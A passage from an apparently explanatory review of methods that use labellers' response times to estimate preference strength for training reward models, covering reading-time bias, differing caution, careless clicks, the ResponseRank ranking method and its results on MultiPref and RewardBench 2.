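They also argue that inferring unfamiliar preferences from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers only a simplified transformer that applies a fixed linear map to a summary of the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, enough choices by one person determine that person's utilities up to a constant, so a different method could recover them.

### Reading time

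In the model, response time starts when a person begins weighing the two responses, but a labelling page starts timing when the responses appear, so the recorded time includes reading. If everyone spends the same time reading, Echenique and colleagues can use three values of λ to estimate the reading time along with the boundary, then subtract the reading time (Theorem 6).

Ignoring reading time can cause large errors. Even if the developer knows the boundary, 4 seconds of uncorrected reading time would shrink the estimate for the 65/35 population from −0.49 to about −0.1. The boundary estimate is more sensitive, because a fixed delay adds an error that grows with λ. In the payment experiment, the researchers did not correct the recorded times for reading. If reading the amounts and pressing a key took 0.3 seconds, that delay would add about 3 to the boundary estimate at 5,000 labels. By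 comparison, a boundary of 1.25 implies that an indifferent person takes 1.6 seconds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fast choices carry information about preference strength than that the exact estimator works on real people.

Longer chatbot responses also take longer to read. Echenique and colleagues suggest accounting for this by adding a feature for length to the utility difference. But that feature would make the model favor one of the responses, whereas two long responses delay the choice regardless of which one is chosen. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that reading time may depend on the text, and they designed their loss so that small errors in estimating reading time have little effect.

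### Caution, distraction and careless clicks

The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If boundaries differ, Proposition 2 shows that the basic estimate of the boundary approaches the lowest one in the population. Suppose half the population has a utility difference of +1 and the other half has −1, but the first half waits for twice as much evidence. The true average is zero. The method applies the lower boundary to everyone, so it estimates the first half's utility difference as only about +0.12 and the average as −0.44.

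Response times let an analyst separate a person's caution from their utility difference, which isn't possible from choices alone. But they don't put different people's utilities on a common scale. If one person's drift, boundary and noise are all twice as large as another's, the two make the same choices in the same times. Even with response times, comparing utility differences between people relies on assuming that their evidence is equally noisy.

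Distraction slows responses, and slow responses get almost no weight. If distraction affects a tenth of everyone's labels, the estimated average shrinks by about a tenth and keeps its sign. But if only the strongly opposed minority in the 65/35 population is distracted, the estimate becomes positive once 24% of their labels are affected.

Careless clicks do more harm because the fastest labels have the most influence. A 4-second label counts about 26 times as much as a 20-second one, so a labeller who knew this could gain influence by answering quickly. The boundary estimate is even more sensitive to fast labels. In the simulated population with utility differences between −0.25 and 0.75, a single label recorded at time zero would lower the two-value estimate from a million labels from 1.25 to about 0.2. A developer can discard implausibly fast labels, but too strict a cut-off would also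 remove genuine fast labels, which the method relies on.

*Time will tell* (2018) gives a criterion for inferring preferences from choices and response times without assuming a particular decision process. The criterion shows which option someone prefers, but calculating average utility also requires knowing how strongly they prefer it.

### Using only the order of response times

*ResponseRank* avoids most of these assumptions by using times only to rank comparisons. The method has four steps:

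1. Group the comparisons so that their times are comparable, for example by annotator and text length.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an artificial item with a strength of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train a reward model so that the gaps between chosen and rejected responses tend to follow the ranking and stay above zero.

The training loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss is the same as in ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

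Grouping by annotator protects the method against differences in speed and caution, since it never compares one person's times with another's. But estimating average utility from response times requires that comparison. If type A always chooses faster than type B because type A cares more, ranking within each annotator removes this difference, just as it would remove a difference in working speed. The method also trains one reward model for everybody, so it can improve estimates of a shared preference but isn't guaranteed to find the average of conflicting ones. Grouping also requires labels to be linked by annotator, at least until the rankings are built.

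In simulations with 50 comparisons per run, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match Bradley–Terry training. The gain was smallest when the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model, and accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7%. When the researchers ranked all the response times together without grouping them, accuracy fell to 69.9%, because they had given the simulated annotators very different speeds.

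The researchers also tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset of real labels of language-model responses that includes how long each annotation took. They trained reward models with several measures of preference strength and evaluated them on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether reward models give better responses higher scores.

| Measure of strength used in the rankings | RewardBench 2 score |
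|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |

As a measure of preference strength, response times did no better than a random order, and both did worse than ignoring strength. The recorded times included other tasks, such as rating separate qualities and writing justifications, which may have hidden any effect of preference strength. Times correlated with text length at 0.47 but with agreement among annotators at only about −0.05.

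That second correlation is weaker evidence against timing than it appears. Agreement measures how one-sided a population's choices are, not how strongly each person feels. If half the annotators have a utility difference of +6 and half have −6, everyone chooses quickly, but agreement is as low as possible. Agreement also can't replace timing for recovering average utility, because it is calculated from the same choices that leave the average undetermined.

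Echenique and colleagues write that standard preference datasets don't yet log response times, but at least one dataset, MultiPref, does. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that researchers can often reconstruct response times from time stamps, even when nobody planned to study timing. But a total time per task isn't enough for the drift-diffusion method. A labelling page would need to record the choice before asking anything else and measure reading time separately, for example by showing the response buttons only once the labeller has finished reading. Even that would not fully separate reading from deciding, since people may start to decide while they read.
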